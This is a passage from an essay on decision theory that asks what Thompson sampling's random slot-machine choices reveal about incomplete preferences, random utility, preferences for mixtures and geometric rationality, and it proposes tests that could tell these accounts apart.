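These gaps are very wide. If the known machine's rate improves from 0.60 to 0.99, the agent still picks the unknown machine a hundredth of the time on its first pull, so the test still finds a gap. Only a rate of 1 would close it. Gaps in human preferences are usually narrower. Thornley's, for example, would close if some raisins were added to the mint. The sampler's gap covers every rate between 0 and 1 because a Beta belief rules none of them out. If the prior were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the gap would cover only known machines with rates in that range.

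The test gives an even stranger answer for two unknown machines. Suppose one has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls and the other 400 times in 1,000. Thompson sampling has a tiny but positive probability of picking the second. Neither machine ranks strictly above or below any known machine, so the two have the same strict relations to everything else. Eliaz and Ok's rule therefore counts them as tied, though the agent hardly seems indifferent between them.

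The conclusion also depends on which other options the observer includes. With only the 0.60 machine and the unknown machine, the table has no zeros, so indifference fits it. The gap appears only when the observer adds the 0.61 machine.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, use more of the information in the table. They choose a threshold λ between 0 and 1 and keep, in each menu, only the options whose probability is at least λ times that of the most likely option. They then check whether the options that remain are the maximal ones under some ranking, which may be incomplete, and they repeat this for every value of λ. The table for the two known machines and the unknown one passes at every threshold, but the ranking changes along the way:

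- With λ up to about 0.64, the unknown machine is in a gap with both known machines.
- With λ between about 0.64 and 0.67, the 0.61 machine is on top and the other two are tied.
- With λ above about 0.67, the 0.61 machine comes first, the 0.60 machine second and the unknown machine last.

The last of these is the ranking by expected payout. The same table can therefore support either an incomplete ranking or the ordinary complete one, depending on how rarely an agent must pick an option before an observer disregards it. Ok and Tserenjigmid don't favour a particular threshold.

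Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, propose a definition of preference that seems more favourable to the incompleteness reading. On their definition, someone prefers a to b only if the attraction to a stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context, so someone who keeps switching between two options has incomplete preferences. But they concede that this may not be a strong argument, because a person with complete preferences might occasionally deviate from them at random. They put more weight on systematic shifts that depend on how an experimenter presents the options. In one study they describe, 48 per cent of people who chose directly between two programmes for a polluted beach chose the full clean-up, but only 12 per cent favoured it when they instead had to name a value that would make the programmes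 equal. Thompson sampling's choice probabilities depend only on its beliefs and the menu, so it does not show the systematic shifts that persuade Cailloux and Destercke in the human case.

### Two machines that share a coin

Describing the agent's preferences as incomplete at least correctly identifies which options it sometimes picks when the machines are independent, but even this can fail when the machines' rates depend on each other.

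A coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, which has a flat prior. One machine pays when the coin lands heads, with probability θ. A second pays when it lands tails, with probability 1 − θ. A third pays with a known probability of 0.4. Given a choice between the known machine and the heads machine, Thompson sampling picks the known one when the drawn θ is below 0.4, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Against the tails machine, it picks the known one when the drawn θ is above 0.6, which also happens 40 per cent of the time. But when all three are available, it never picks the known machine, because either θ or 1 − θ is always at least 0.5.

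The agent's choices violate the Condorcet axiom. When offered the known machine and either one of the other two machines, the agent sometimes chooses the known machine. The axiom therefore requires the agent to sometimes choose it from the full menu, but the agent never does. No ranking, complete or incomplete, can make the known machine maximal in both pairs but not in the full menu, because an option that isn't maximal in the full menu is ranked below some other option, and so isn't maximal when paired with that option either.

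The comparison with two independent unknown machines shows how much two-way choices can hide.

| Probability of picking | Independent rates | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.4 machine against either rival | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Either rival against the other | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The 0.4 machine from all three | 0.16 | 0 |
| Each rival from all three | 0.42 | 0.50 |

An observer who saw only choices between pairs couldn't tell the two situations apart, even with the exact choice probabilities for every pair. The agent picks the known machine when both draws fall below 0.4, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the rates are independent.

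The shared-coin table does pass the experimentation test, with the heads and tails machines tied above the known one. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an abstract example with the same structure. Before each choice, a person draws one of two complete rankings, either y over x over z or z over x over y. Option x beats z under the first ranking and y under the second, but it is never the best of the three, so the example fails the incompleteness test and passes the experimentation test. Their example is a random utility model, which explains random choices using only complete rankings.

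Avoiding the 0.4 machine is right here, because an agent that tossed a second, fair coin to choose between the heads machine and the tails machine would get a payout half the time whatever θ is. The problem is the assumption that someone with incomplete preferences might choose any maximal option.

### Choosing what is best under some hypothesis

The obvious repair is to represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, as Dubra and colleagues do. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) compares an agent with such a set to a coalition of different individuals who follow the Pareto rule, so that the coalition ranks one option above another only when at least one member prefers it and none prefers the other.

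The slot machines fit this form if we treat "getting to pull machine i" as the outcome of a choice, and each hypothesis about the rates as a utility function that gives machine i the value θᵢ. A lottery is then a random choice of machine. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another when the first pays at least as often as the second under every hypothesis. This ranking is transitive and satisfies independence. Continuity is more complicated, because the usual versions of that axiom are no longer equivalent without completeness. Evren cites a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler, which implies that if an incomplete ranking has any strict preferences, the sets of lotteries strictly better and strictly worse than each lottery can't all be open while the sets of weakly better and weakly worse ones are all closed.

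Isaac Levi's rule for choosing with such a set permits only E-admissible options, meaning those that are best in the menu under at least one member of the set. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, which Levi wrote with Schervish, Seidenfeld and others, compares this rule with maximality in a case very close to the shared coin. One option is worth 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another is worth 0 and then 1, and a third is worth 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state is between 0.25 and 0.75. No option beats another under every probability in that range, so all three are maximal. But the constant option is never the best of the three, so only the other two are E-admissible. A more cautious rule, which picks the option with the highest worst-case expectation, selects only the constant one.

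Thompson sampling picks only E-admissible options, because every option it picks is best under some hypothesis. With the shared coin, the 0.4 machine is maximal but not E-admissible, so the sampler never picks it.

Someone who wants to keep maximality can instead enlarge the menu. If the agent may also choose an even mixture of the heads and tails machines, that mixture pays half the time under every hypothesis, so it strictly beats the 0.4 machine. Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem by Peter Walley that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the menu contains all mixtures of its options and the set of probabilities is closed and convex. Evren discusses the same pattern, in which an even mixture of p and q beats r although p, q and r are pairwise incomparable. He also favours a rule that excludes r from the three-way choice.

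Even with a larger menu, the options that incomplete preferences permit don't match the ones Thompson sampling picks. The even mixture is maximal, and it is also E-admissible because it ties for best when θ is exactly 0.5. But a flat prior gives that single value of θ probability zero, so the sampler never picks the mixture from a menu that also includes the heads and tails machines. The sampler also never picks a machine known never to pay over an ordinary unknown machine, although the two tie if the unknown rate is zero, which makes the known machine E-admissible in that pair. The agent picks an option only if the hypotheses under which it is best have positive total probability, and this condition requires information about probability as well as a set of hypotheses.

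It also matters which hypotheses belong to the set. Levi's rule uses a convex set of probabilities, which includes every average of its members, whereas Thompson sampling acts only on hypotheses that it can draw. Suppose the agent knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and that the known machine pays with probability 0.9. Under each hypothesis, one of the other machines pays every time, so Thompson sampling never picks the known machine. A convex set would include the even-odds belief, under which the heads and tails machines each pay with probability 0.5 and the known machine is by far the best. The known machine is therefore E-admissible under Levi's rule. With one pull left, an expected utility maximiser would choose it and earn 0.9 on average, while the sampler would earn 0.5.

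The repair therefore works if the set contains the hypotheses the agent can draw and no averages of them, and if the agent ignores hypotheses with probability zero. It is less simple than the original idea, because E-admissibility depends on the whole menu and can't be determined from pairwise comparisons. The pairwise ranking of the three machines is the same for independent rates and for the shared coin (every pair has a gap), so only the set of hypotheses behind the ranking can explain why the choices differ.

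### Adding a draw to the incomplete ranking

Even a set that correctly separates the options the agent sometimes picks from those it never picks doesn't give the probability of each choice. Karni and Safra (2016), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, point out that the representation doesn't indicate which of two incomparable options a person will choose. They add that the two needn't be equally likely, since an option that is "almost better" than the other should be chosen more often.

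Their solution is to attach a probability to each member of the set. They imagine a person whose beliefs and tastes depend on mood, and they call each possible mood a state of mind. Every state of mind is a complete ranking that satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and the person's incomplete ranking contains only the strict preferences on which all the states of mind agree. When a choice comes up, one state of mind ω occurs with probability μ(ω) and settles it. The probability of choosing option f from menu M is

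P(f, M) = Σ μ(ω)/n(ω),

where the sum covers the states of mind in which f is among the best options in M, and n(ω) is the number of options tied for best in that state of mind. If the person strictly prefers f to g, all the states of mind favour f and it wins with probability 1. If the two are incomparable, the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

This becomes the formula for Thompson sampling if we replace moods with hypotheses and μ with the agent's current beliefs. Karni and Safra work with a finite number of states of mind, so to show the match we can limit the running example to ten possible rates. Suppose the unknown machine's rate is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. Four of these values exceed 0.6, so the agent picks the unknown machine over the 0.60 machine with probability 0.4.

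Karni has continued this work. *Incomplete risk attitudes and random choice behavior* (2021) treats choices between incomparable risky options as random, and in *Irresolute choice behavior* (2024), random draws of signals govern decisions under certainty, uncertainty and risk. Karni and Safra also relate their probabilities to a theory by Stefania Minardi and Andrei Savochkin in which indecision comes in degrees, so a person can be more confident that f is at least as good as g than that h is at least as good as k. In those terms, the agent would lean towards the 0.60 machine to degree 0.6.

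What the agent learns changes only the probabilities μ. After 100 pulls of the unknown machine, Thompson sampling almost always picks it over the 0.60 machine if it has paid 80 times, and almost never if it has paid 40 times. The incomplete ranking is the same in both cases, and the same as before the first pull, so an observer who knew only the ranking could not tell which machine the agent would probably pick. Karni and Safra's model supplies probabilities at a given time, but it would need a separate rule for revising them as payouts come in. Thompson sampling uses Bayes' rule, which makes sense for hypotheses about a machine but has no obvious counterpart for moods.

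Moods and hypotheses also differ when the agent looks ahead. Karni and Safra let a person choose between menus before knowing which mood will occur. The person values a menu by averaging, over moods, the utility of the best option in each mood. If those utilities are the payout rates under each hypothesis, the menu containing the 0.60 machine and the unknown machine is worth 0.68 for one pull, the expected value of the higher of the two rates. Thompson sampling earns only 0.56 from the same menu. The values differ because a person in the mood for Beethoven really will enjoy Beethoven more, whereas drawing a hypothesis does not make it true. An agent that draws a rate of 0.9 for the unknown machine will pull it, even though by the agent's own beliefs the machine will pay only half the time.

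## Explanations of the same choices with complete preferences

Karni and Safra derive choice probabilities from an incomplete ranking by adding a random draw among complete rankings. The draw alone is enough to predict every choice, so an observer could drop the incomplete ranking. Economists can also explain random choice without preferential gaps, and several of their accounts exactly reproduce Thompson sampling's choice between the 0.60 machine and the unknown machine.

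### A new ranking for every choice

In a random utility model, the agent draws a complete ranking before each choice and takes the available option it ranks highest. P(x, S) is the total probability of the rankings that put x at the top of S. *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) is an early treatment. The agent has complete preferences whenever it chooses, but they can change from one choice to the next.

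Thompson sampling has this form. Each drawn rate for the unknown machine puts the machines in some order, and with the 0.61 machine, the 0.60 machine and the unknown one, only three orders have any probability:

| Drawn rate of the unknown machine | Order, best first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.61 | unknown, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Between 0.60 and 0.61 | 0.61, unknown, 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Below 0.60 | 0.61, 0.60, unknown | 0.60 |

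These three probabilities generate the sampler's choices from every menu of the three machines. For example, the unknown machine beats the 0.60 machine in the first two rows, so the sampler chooses it over the 0.60 machine with probability 0.40.

Every random utility model satisfies a condition called Regularity: removing options from a menu never makes a remaining option less likely. With only three options, Regularity is also sufficient, a result that Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, credit to Block and Marschak. With four options there are further conditions. Let k be the 0.60 machine and let x, y and z be independent unknown machines. One of the conditions is

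P(k, {k,x}) + P(k, {k,x,y,z}) ≥ P(k, {k,x,y}) + P(k, {k,x,z}).

For the sampler, the left side is 0.6 + 0.216 = 0.816 and the right side is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The difference is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, which is the probability of drawing an order in which k ranks above x but below both y and z. The condition holds for every random utility model because the difference is always a probability of this kind, which can't be negative.

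Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved the version for lotteries in *Random Expected Utility*. They showed that a table of choice probabilities over finite menus of lotteries comes from a random draw of vNM utility functions if and only if it satisfies four conditions. The first two are Regularity and a form of continuity. The third, extremeness, means that the agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. The fourth, linearity, is independence applied to random choice, so mixing the same lottery into every option does not change the choice probabilities.

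To check linearity on the slot machines, suppose that whichever machine the agent picks will run only if a fair coin lands heads. This halves the value of both machines under every hypothesis, so the agent still picks the unknown machine whenever the drawn rate is above 0.6, and the split stays at 60–40. Each drawn ranking satisfies independence, so the random choices do too.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, point out that if random noise is instead added independently to the value of each lottery, the ranking the agent acts on violates independence with probability one, even though the underlying values are expected utilities. A common example is the logit rule, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(ηu), where u is the option's expected utility. To match the sampler's 60–40 split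 between machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5, η must be about 4.05. But the logit agent then takes the 0.61 machine over the 0.60 machine only 51 per cent of the time, whereas the sampler always does. With the coin in front of both machines, the logit agent's 60–40 split shrinks to 55–45. So Thompson sampling is a random utility model, but not one of the noisy ones that economists most often fit.

This explanation is again weak because hypotheses differ from moods. In the usual interpretation, choosing by the drawn ranking satisfies the agent, so adding an option to the menu never leaves the agent worse off, as Fudenberg and colleagues note. But a Thompson sampler with one pull left is worse off when the unknown machine is added to a menu that had only the 0.60 machine, because its average falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

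Random utility also probably doesn't show that the agent has complete preferences in any interesting sense, because no single complete ranking persists from one choice to the next. For choices from a given menu, "incomplete preferences with a draw added" and "complete preferences redrawn each time" describe the same model.

### One goal and a cheap method

An agent can also have a single complete ranking that never changes and still choose at random, if the randomness comes from its method. Suppose that it ranks outcomes by total payouts over T pulls, but can run only some rules because the others need too much time or memory. It then looks for the rule π that maximises

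E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π]

among the rules it can run, where rₜ is 1 if pull t pays and 0 otherwise. If backward induction is one of them, the agent has no need of randomness. If it isn't, Thompson sampling may be the best rule left.

The sampler's earnings fit this account quite well. Averaged over all the records it could have, its expected payouts on the first five pulls are 0.560, 0.576, 0.589, 0.600 and 0.608, while the known machine pays a steady 0.600. The sampler is 0.075 payouts behind after four pulls and starts to catch up on the fifth, as one would expect from someone who gives up a little now to learn something useful later. The account also puts the goal where an engineer would, unlike Ok and Tserenjigmid's experimentation test.

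Long-run reward explains individual pulls less well, because the sampler still explores on the last pull, when no later pull can benefit from what it learns. Exploring also doesn't require randomness, since upper-confidence-bound algorithms explore without it. Long-run reward therefore explains why the agent tries the unknown machine at all, but not why it leaves the timing to a random draw. The agent may do that just because the algorithm is convenient.

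The approximation account also makes no predictions until someone specifies the limit on computation, because almost any policy is the best available under some sufficiently tight limit. It is hard to imagine a limit under which the sampler's choices in the four-pull problem would be the best available, since an agent that can draw from Beta distributions could presumably follow the optimal plan there.

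### Wanting the mixture itself

A third possibility is that the agent randomises because it prefers the resulting mixture to either machine. The idea goes back to *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries* (Machina, 1985). The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries, including mixtures of the options on the menu, and it picks the mixture that ranks highest. It may be indifferent between two lotteries but strictly prefer a mixture of them to both. Independence rules this out, so the agent's preferences violate independence although they are complete.

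One such ranking matches Thompson sampling exactly on the two machines. Let the known machine pay with probability c, let q be the probability of taking it, and suppose the agent scores each mixture by

V(q) = qc − q²/2.

The derivative is c − q, which is zero at q = c, and the second derivative is −1, so this is the maximum. The agent takes the known machine with probability c, just as the sampler does on its first pull. At c = 0.6 the scores are:

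- 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.36/2 = 0.18 for the 60–40 mixture
- 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 for the known machine alone
- 0 for the unknown machine alone

The known machine outscores the unknown one, so under independence it would also have to outscore every mixture of the two. It doesn't.

The formula looks contrived, but it belongs to a family that Fudenberg and colleagues study under the name of additive perturbed utility. In these models the agent chooses probabilities p(x) to maximise

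Σ [u(x)p(x) − k(p(x))],

where k is a convex function that penalises putting a lot of probability on one option. Give the machines their actual chances of paying on the next pull, c and 0.5, as utilities, and let k(p) = p²/4. The sum then works out as qc − q²/2 + 1/4. The added 1/4 is the same for every q and changes nothing.

Fudenberg and colleagues also suggest a motive for the penalty. The agent is unsure of its own utilities and randomises as a hedge, acting as if a hostile Nature could shift those utilities, at some loss to itself, after seeing the probabilities the agent has chosen. With the quadratic penalty, Nature loses ε² by shifting an option's utility by ε, and its best move is to lower each option's utility by half the probability the agent gives it. At the 60–40 mixture, Nature cuts the known machine's utility from 0.6 to 0.3 and the unknown one's from 0.5 to 0.3, so the agent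 gains nothing by moving probability from one to the other.

The match fails on other menus. When the menu contains only the 0.61 and 0.60 machines, the same score is highest at probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, but the sampler takes the 0.61 machine every time. When the unknown machine is added, the score is highest at about 0.41, 0.39 and 0.19, while the sampler's probabilities are 0.61, 0 and 0.39. Changing k wouldn't help, because in every model of this family, if x is more likely than y in one menu, x can't be less likely than y in another. The sampler violates this condition: it takes the 0.60 machine more often than the unknown one when those are the only two, but less often when the 0.61 machine is also available. The penalty could be allowed to depend on the option and the menu as well as the probability, but Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the additive form then has no content.

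The penalty would also have to change as the sampler learns. After the unknown machine pays out on its first pull, the sampler takes a known machine with probability c² instead of c. To match that, the penalty would have to change from q²/2 to (2/3)q^(3/2), and it would have to change again after the next pull. A preference for mixtures that changes with every payout, just as Bayes' rule changes beliefs, looks like a belief described as a preference.

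*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) works out the general consequences of Machina's idea. Its agent cares only about the final distribution of prizes and never ranks a lottery above one that dominates it, meaning one that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every prize level and a higher chance of reaching some. Such an agent would not choose as Thompson sampling does on the last pull, because a 0.6 chance of the prize dominates a 0.5 chance, and a dominated option never enters an optimal mixture. The agent with the score qc − q²/2 must therefore care about which machine it pulls as well as what the machine pays.

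They also prove that, if the ranking is continuous, an agent who randomises for any reason other than breaking ties must violate Regularity somewhere. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and scores a mixture by multiplying its two expected utilities. Option x is worth 1 on the first function and 0 on the second, y is worth 0 and 1, and z is worth 0.45 on both. When all three are available, the best mixture is half x and half y, which scores 0.25, while z scores about 0.20. Without y, x is of little use, and the best mixture is x with probability 1/11 and z otherwise. Removing y therefore cuts the chance of x from 0.50 to 0.09, which violates Regularity. Whether machines are independent or related, removing one never lowers the chance that Thompson sampling picks another, because a machine that was best under a drawn hypothesis is still best after others are gone.

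A simpler case shows the same mismatch without the theorem. Suppose the casino installs a button that pulls the known machine with probability 0.6 and the unknown one with probability 0.4, and the agent must choose between the button and the known machine. An agent that wants the 60–40 mixture will always press the button, but a Thompson sampler will press it only 40 per cent of the time, because the button has the higher payout rate only when the rate it draws for the unknown machine exceeds 0.6. Overall, the Thompson sampler will pull the known machine with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so it does not seem to have wanted the mixture.

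### Garrabrant's geometric averages

In a series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant has defended Thompson sampling with a different score for mixtures. The score uses the geometric average, which for a positive quantity X is G[X] = exp(E[ln X]), the exponential of its average logarithm. For each hypothesis, Garrabrant's agent considers the probability that a mixture will select the action that is best under that hypothesis. It chooses the mixture with the highest geometric average of these probabilities, weighted by its belief in each hypothesis. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, by another writer, is a later attempt to rebuild the idea from small pieces.

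With the 0.60 machine and the unknown one, hypotheses with a total weight of 0.6 favour the known machine and the rest favour the unknown one. The agent maximises

q^0.6 (1−q)^0.4.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/q = 0.4/(1−q), so q = 0.6. This mixture scores about 0.51. Either machine alone scores 0, because the product is zero if any group of hypotheses gets no chance. With an ordinary average, the agent would maximise 0.6q + 0.4(1−q) and always pull the known machine. Garrabrant compares the geometric version to proportional representation, in which each hypothesis gets a share of the choices equal to its probability.

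He gives two main reasons for wanting this. One is that a hypothesis's influence depends on its probability and not on how much would be at stake if it were true, so a far-fetched hypothesis that predicts an astronomical reward can't control what the agent does. The other is that it helps the agent learn. For example, a hypothesis might be correct except that it predicts wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. An agent that maximises its next reward and gives this hypothesis enough weight will never take the action, so it will never find out that there are no wolves. A Thompson sampler occasionally acts on a hypothesis under which the action is best, and each time the wolves don't appear, the false hypothesis loses weight.

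The standard remedy, trying a random action with a small probability that shrinks over time, can fail. Suppose the agent experiments with probability 1/t on day t, and the false hypothesis predicts wolves only on days that are powers of two. After the first day, the chance that the agent never experiments on any of those days is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 0.29. The agent could then follow the false hypothesis on those days forever. A Thompson sampler keeps trying the action on just the days when its hypotheses disagree. If the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability, the sampler's chance of acting correctly therefore approaches 1, at least when the best action is better by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero.

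This is a good argument for exploring, but it counts against short-sighted agents. Garrabrant has his agents maximise the next reward, mostly for simplicity. A planner that cared about many future rewards might also test for wolves, but it would first weigh the information against the risk, which would matter if the wolves were real.

Unlike the quadratic score, the geometric score gives the sampler's probabilities for every menu, but it takes them as inputs. The exponents 0.6 and 0.4 are the probabilities that each machine is best, and the agent recalculates them whenever the menu changes. The 60–40 mixture is the best available in the two-machine menu, but it scores 0 when the 0.61 machine is added. The score therefore ranks mixtures completely within each menu but doesn't provide a single ranking across menus.

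The result also depends on which uncertainty the agent averages in the ordinary way and which it averages geometrically. Garrabrant has the agent use ordinary averages within a hypothesis and geometric ones between hypotheses. If the agent treated "the unknown machine pays half the time" as one hypothesis, no hypotheses would disagree, and it would always pull the known machine. At the other extreme, if it drew each machine's next result instead of its rate and broke ties evenly, it would pull the known machine 55 per cent of the time. Garrabrant accepts that where to draw the boundary depends on context.

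His general definition does involve a fixed ranking. An agent is geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution over utility functions U such that it weakly prefers lottery M to lottery L exactly when

G_U[E_M U] ≥ G_U[E_L U].

A vNM agent is the special case with only one utility function. With more than one, the agent sometimes strictly prefers a lottery to every outcome in it, which a vNM agent never does. Garrabrant concludes that the independence axiom must be dropped.

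His example is a married couple, treated as one agent. Alice would rather move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and Bob feels more strongly. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would love and Alice would like about as much as Boston. The utilities below fit the story, with California worth 0.5 to Alice and 3 to Bob. With equal weights, the geometric average is the square root of the product of the two utilities, so ranking the options by product gives the same order.

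| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 2.48 | 1.49 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 2.60 | 1.30 |

If California is not a possibility, the couple choose Boston. If both options include an 80 per cent chance of moving to California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well in the cases where they move to California. This reversal violates Independence. If the California job falls through, Garrabrant thinks they should keep to the plan and move to Atlanta.

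The couple can compare any two plans, so their preferences are complete. It is less certain that they violate independence. If "Atlanta after Bob missed out on California" counts as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", a single utility function can fit their choices, but the axiom then becomes much harder to violate. One might also object that the couple's rule for sharing things fairly between two people is not a preference. That objection is stronger against Thompson sampling, because Alice and Bob both have a claim to be treated fairly, and it is hard to see why a false hypothesis about a slot machine should have one.

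### Opponents who predict and agents who forget

All the arguments against randomising so far rest on the assumption that it affects only which option is chosen. When it has other effects, an ordinary expected utility maximiser can have good reason to toss a coin.

Suppose two machines pay with known probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, but before each pull the casino switches one of them off. The casino wants to pay out as little as possible. It knows the agent's policy but can't see the result of any coin the agent flips to choose a machine. An agent that always pulls the same machine gets nothing, because the casino switches that machine off. An agent that pulls the 0.6 machine with probability q earns 0.5(1−q) on average if the casino switches that machine off, and 0.6q if it switches off the other. The casino will choose whichever is smaller, so the agent does best to make them equal. That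 gives q = 5/11 and an average of 3/11 of a payout per pull, or about 0.27.

This is consistent with the vNM axioms, because independence concerns mixtures of fixed lotteries, and here the casino's response changes the lotteries whenever q changes. But the case doesn't explain Thompson sampling. The best policy pulls the *better* machine slightly less than half the time, and an agent using the sampler's 60–40 split would earn only 0.20 per pull.

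The same reasoning applies to learning over many rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a long-established result that no deterministic rule is Hannan consistent, which means guaranteeing a long-run average payoff at least as good as that of the best fixed response to how often the environment made each of its moves. Suppose a casino with two machines can simulate a deterministic agent. It makes the machine the agent is about to pull fail and the other one pay. After T pulls the agent has won nothing, while at least one machine has paid out at least T/2 times when the agent wasn't pulling it. Randomising protects against this, and certain perturbed utility rules are Hannan consistent. The regret bounds for Thompson sampling assume fixed payout rates, so they don't provide this guarantee.

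Forgetting can also give an agent a reason to randomise. Suppose an agent has two pulls and wins a prize only if it uses each of two machines once, but it can't remember on either pull whether it has already made the other pull. If it follows a deterministic rule, it makes the same choice both times and never wins. If it instead pulls the first machine with probability q each time, it wins with probability 2q(1−q), which is highest at q = 1/2, when it wins half the time. An agent with a memory would win every time. In the running example, the machines don't react to the sampler, and the sampler keeps a full count of payouts and failures, so neither prediction nor forgetting gives it a reason to randomise.

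### What one kind of menu leaves open

Suppose an observer repeatedly offers the agent a choice between the unknown machine and a known one, varying the known machine's payout rate c from 0 to 1 and resetting the agent's beliefs each time. If the agent takes the known machine with probability exactly c, the observer still can't tell which vNM axiom, if any, the agent has dropped. The agent might have an incomplete ranking and settle each choice by a random draw. It might instead have complete preferences that violate independence, and maximise qc − q²/2, where q is its probability of taking the known machine. Or it might simply want payouts and use Thompson sampling to get them, in which case its goal satisfies all four axioms.

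Fudenberg and colleagues cite a proof of a more general equivalence. For a fixed menu with known utilities, every sufficiently smooth random utility model can be rewritten as maximising expected utility minus a convex penalty. If the belief about the unknown rate has cumulative distribution F, the penalty is the integral of F⁻¹ from 0 to q, which is q²/2 for a flat prior. Repeating the same choice can't distinguish the two models, because both give the same probabilities and repetition only measures those more precisely.

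Other axioms are just as hard to test this way. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) shows that a large class of non-transitive preferences produces the same choice probabilities as a transitive model with a convex penalty, on one set of options whose values vary. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest that telling the two apart would take another type of data, such as decision times or brain imaging. Similarly, Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that one can't test expected utility on random choices without first assuming some model of the randomness.

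Comparisons may also be missing from a record of someone's preferences only because the observer hasn't seen them. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) starts from an incomplete list of what someone weakly or strictly prefers and establishes when a complete ranking with a liking for mixtures could account for it.

Adding a menu with the 0.61 and 0.60 machines, or one with the known machine and the button, is enough to distinguish the quadratic score from Thompson sampling. Neither menu distinguishes an agent with a randomly drawn ranking from one that pursues a fixed goal by random draws, because those two agents make the same choices from every menu of machines.

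## Tests that separate the explanations, in people and in language models

To find out why an agent randomises, an observer has to change something about the choice. Economists have tried most of the useful changes on people, usually with small lotteries for real money.

### Seven changes to a choice

To get a baseline, the experimenter offers the agent the same two options many times, holds its beliefs fixed, and records how often it takes each. If the agent sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, the experimenter makes the following changes one at a time.

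1. Sweeten one option slightly. An agent that was breaking a tie now takes the sweetened option every time. An agent with a gap can go on choosing both. If the agent draws a ranking at random or wants a mixture, its probabilities will usually shift a little towards the sweetened option.
2. Remove feedback, so that the agent learns nothing from its choices. Exploring is now worthless, and an agent that varied its choices in order to learn will stop. The other explanations predict no change.
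3. Announce the last round. Learning is worthless here too, because there are no later choices to improve, so an agent that explores for a reason will take whatever it expects to be best.
4. Offer a coin flip between the options for a small fee. Someone who wants the mixture may pay. Someone who is indifferent won't, and nor will someone acting on a drawn expected-utility ranking, because the flip can't beat the better option and costs money. Someone with a gap might do either, since the flip minus the fee may be incomparable with both options.
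5. Offer deferral at a small cost, or let the agent answer that it doesn't know. A gap is a reason to accept and a tie isn't. But deferral also appeals to anyone who expects to learn something by waiting.
6. Ask the same question several times in a row, announce the repetition, and pay for only one answer. Someone who wants a mixture can build it by varying the answers. A mood that lasts a few minutes should give the same answer each time, while noise that is fresh at every question should not.
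7. Vary the menu. Ties, gaps and drawn rankings each restrict how the probabilities can change as options come and go, and an agent that wants mixtures must violate Regularity somewhere.

### What a Thompson sampler does when the choice changes

In the sampler's first choice, between the 0.60 machine and the unknown one, raising the known rate to 0.63 lowers the probability of pulling the unknown machine from 0.40 to 0.37. This rules out a tie but not a gap.

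The result changes once the agent has data. If the unknown machine has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls, the sampler pulls it about half the time against a known 0.60 machine, but only about one time in forty against a known 0.63 machine. But someone who can't choose between mint and pistachio may be no closer to choosing after a thousand cups of each. It therefore helps to run the sweetening test both before and after the agent learns about the options. Missing information is the likelier source of the apparent gap if it shrinks as data come in, and taste is the likelier source if it persists.

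To remove feedback, suppose the machines pay into a locked box that the agent opens only at the end. With four pulls, an optimal planner who can see the results starts with the unknown machine and expects 2.433 payouts. If it can't see them, it pulls the known machine every time and expects 2.4. The sampler's first choice doesn't depend on whether it will see the results. Without feedback its beliefs never change, so it pulls the unknown machine with probability 0.4 on every round and averages 4 × 0.56 = 2.24 payouts, compared with 2.325 when it could see the results. Over 1,000 pulls it would still choose the unknown machine about 40% of the time, and would average 40 fewer payouts than if it always pulled the known one.

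Announcing the last round has the same effect. With no evidence about the unknown machine, a planner takes the known one on the last pull, while the sampler still has a 0.40 probability of pulling the unknown one. The test therefore detects exploration by an agent that explores optimally, but not by the sampler. Random choices that persist on an announced last round can still come from a rule for learning. If the sampler were modified to take the machine with the higher expected rate on the last pull, it would pass the test without changing its earlier choices.

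On two of the other tests, a standard sampler behaves like someone who draws a new ranking for each question. When both machines are available, it never pays for a coin flip between them. When asked three times in a row without feedback, it gives mixed answers 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³ − 0.4³).

### Asking people the same question again

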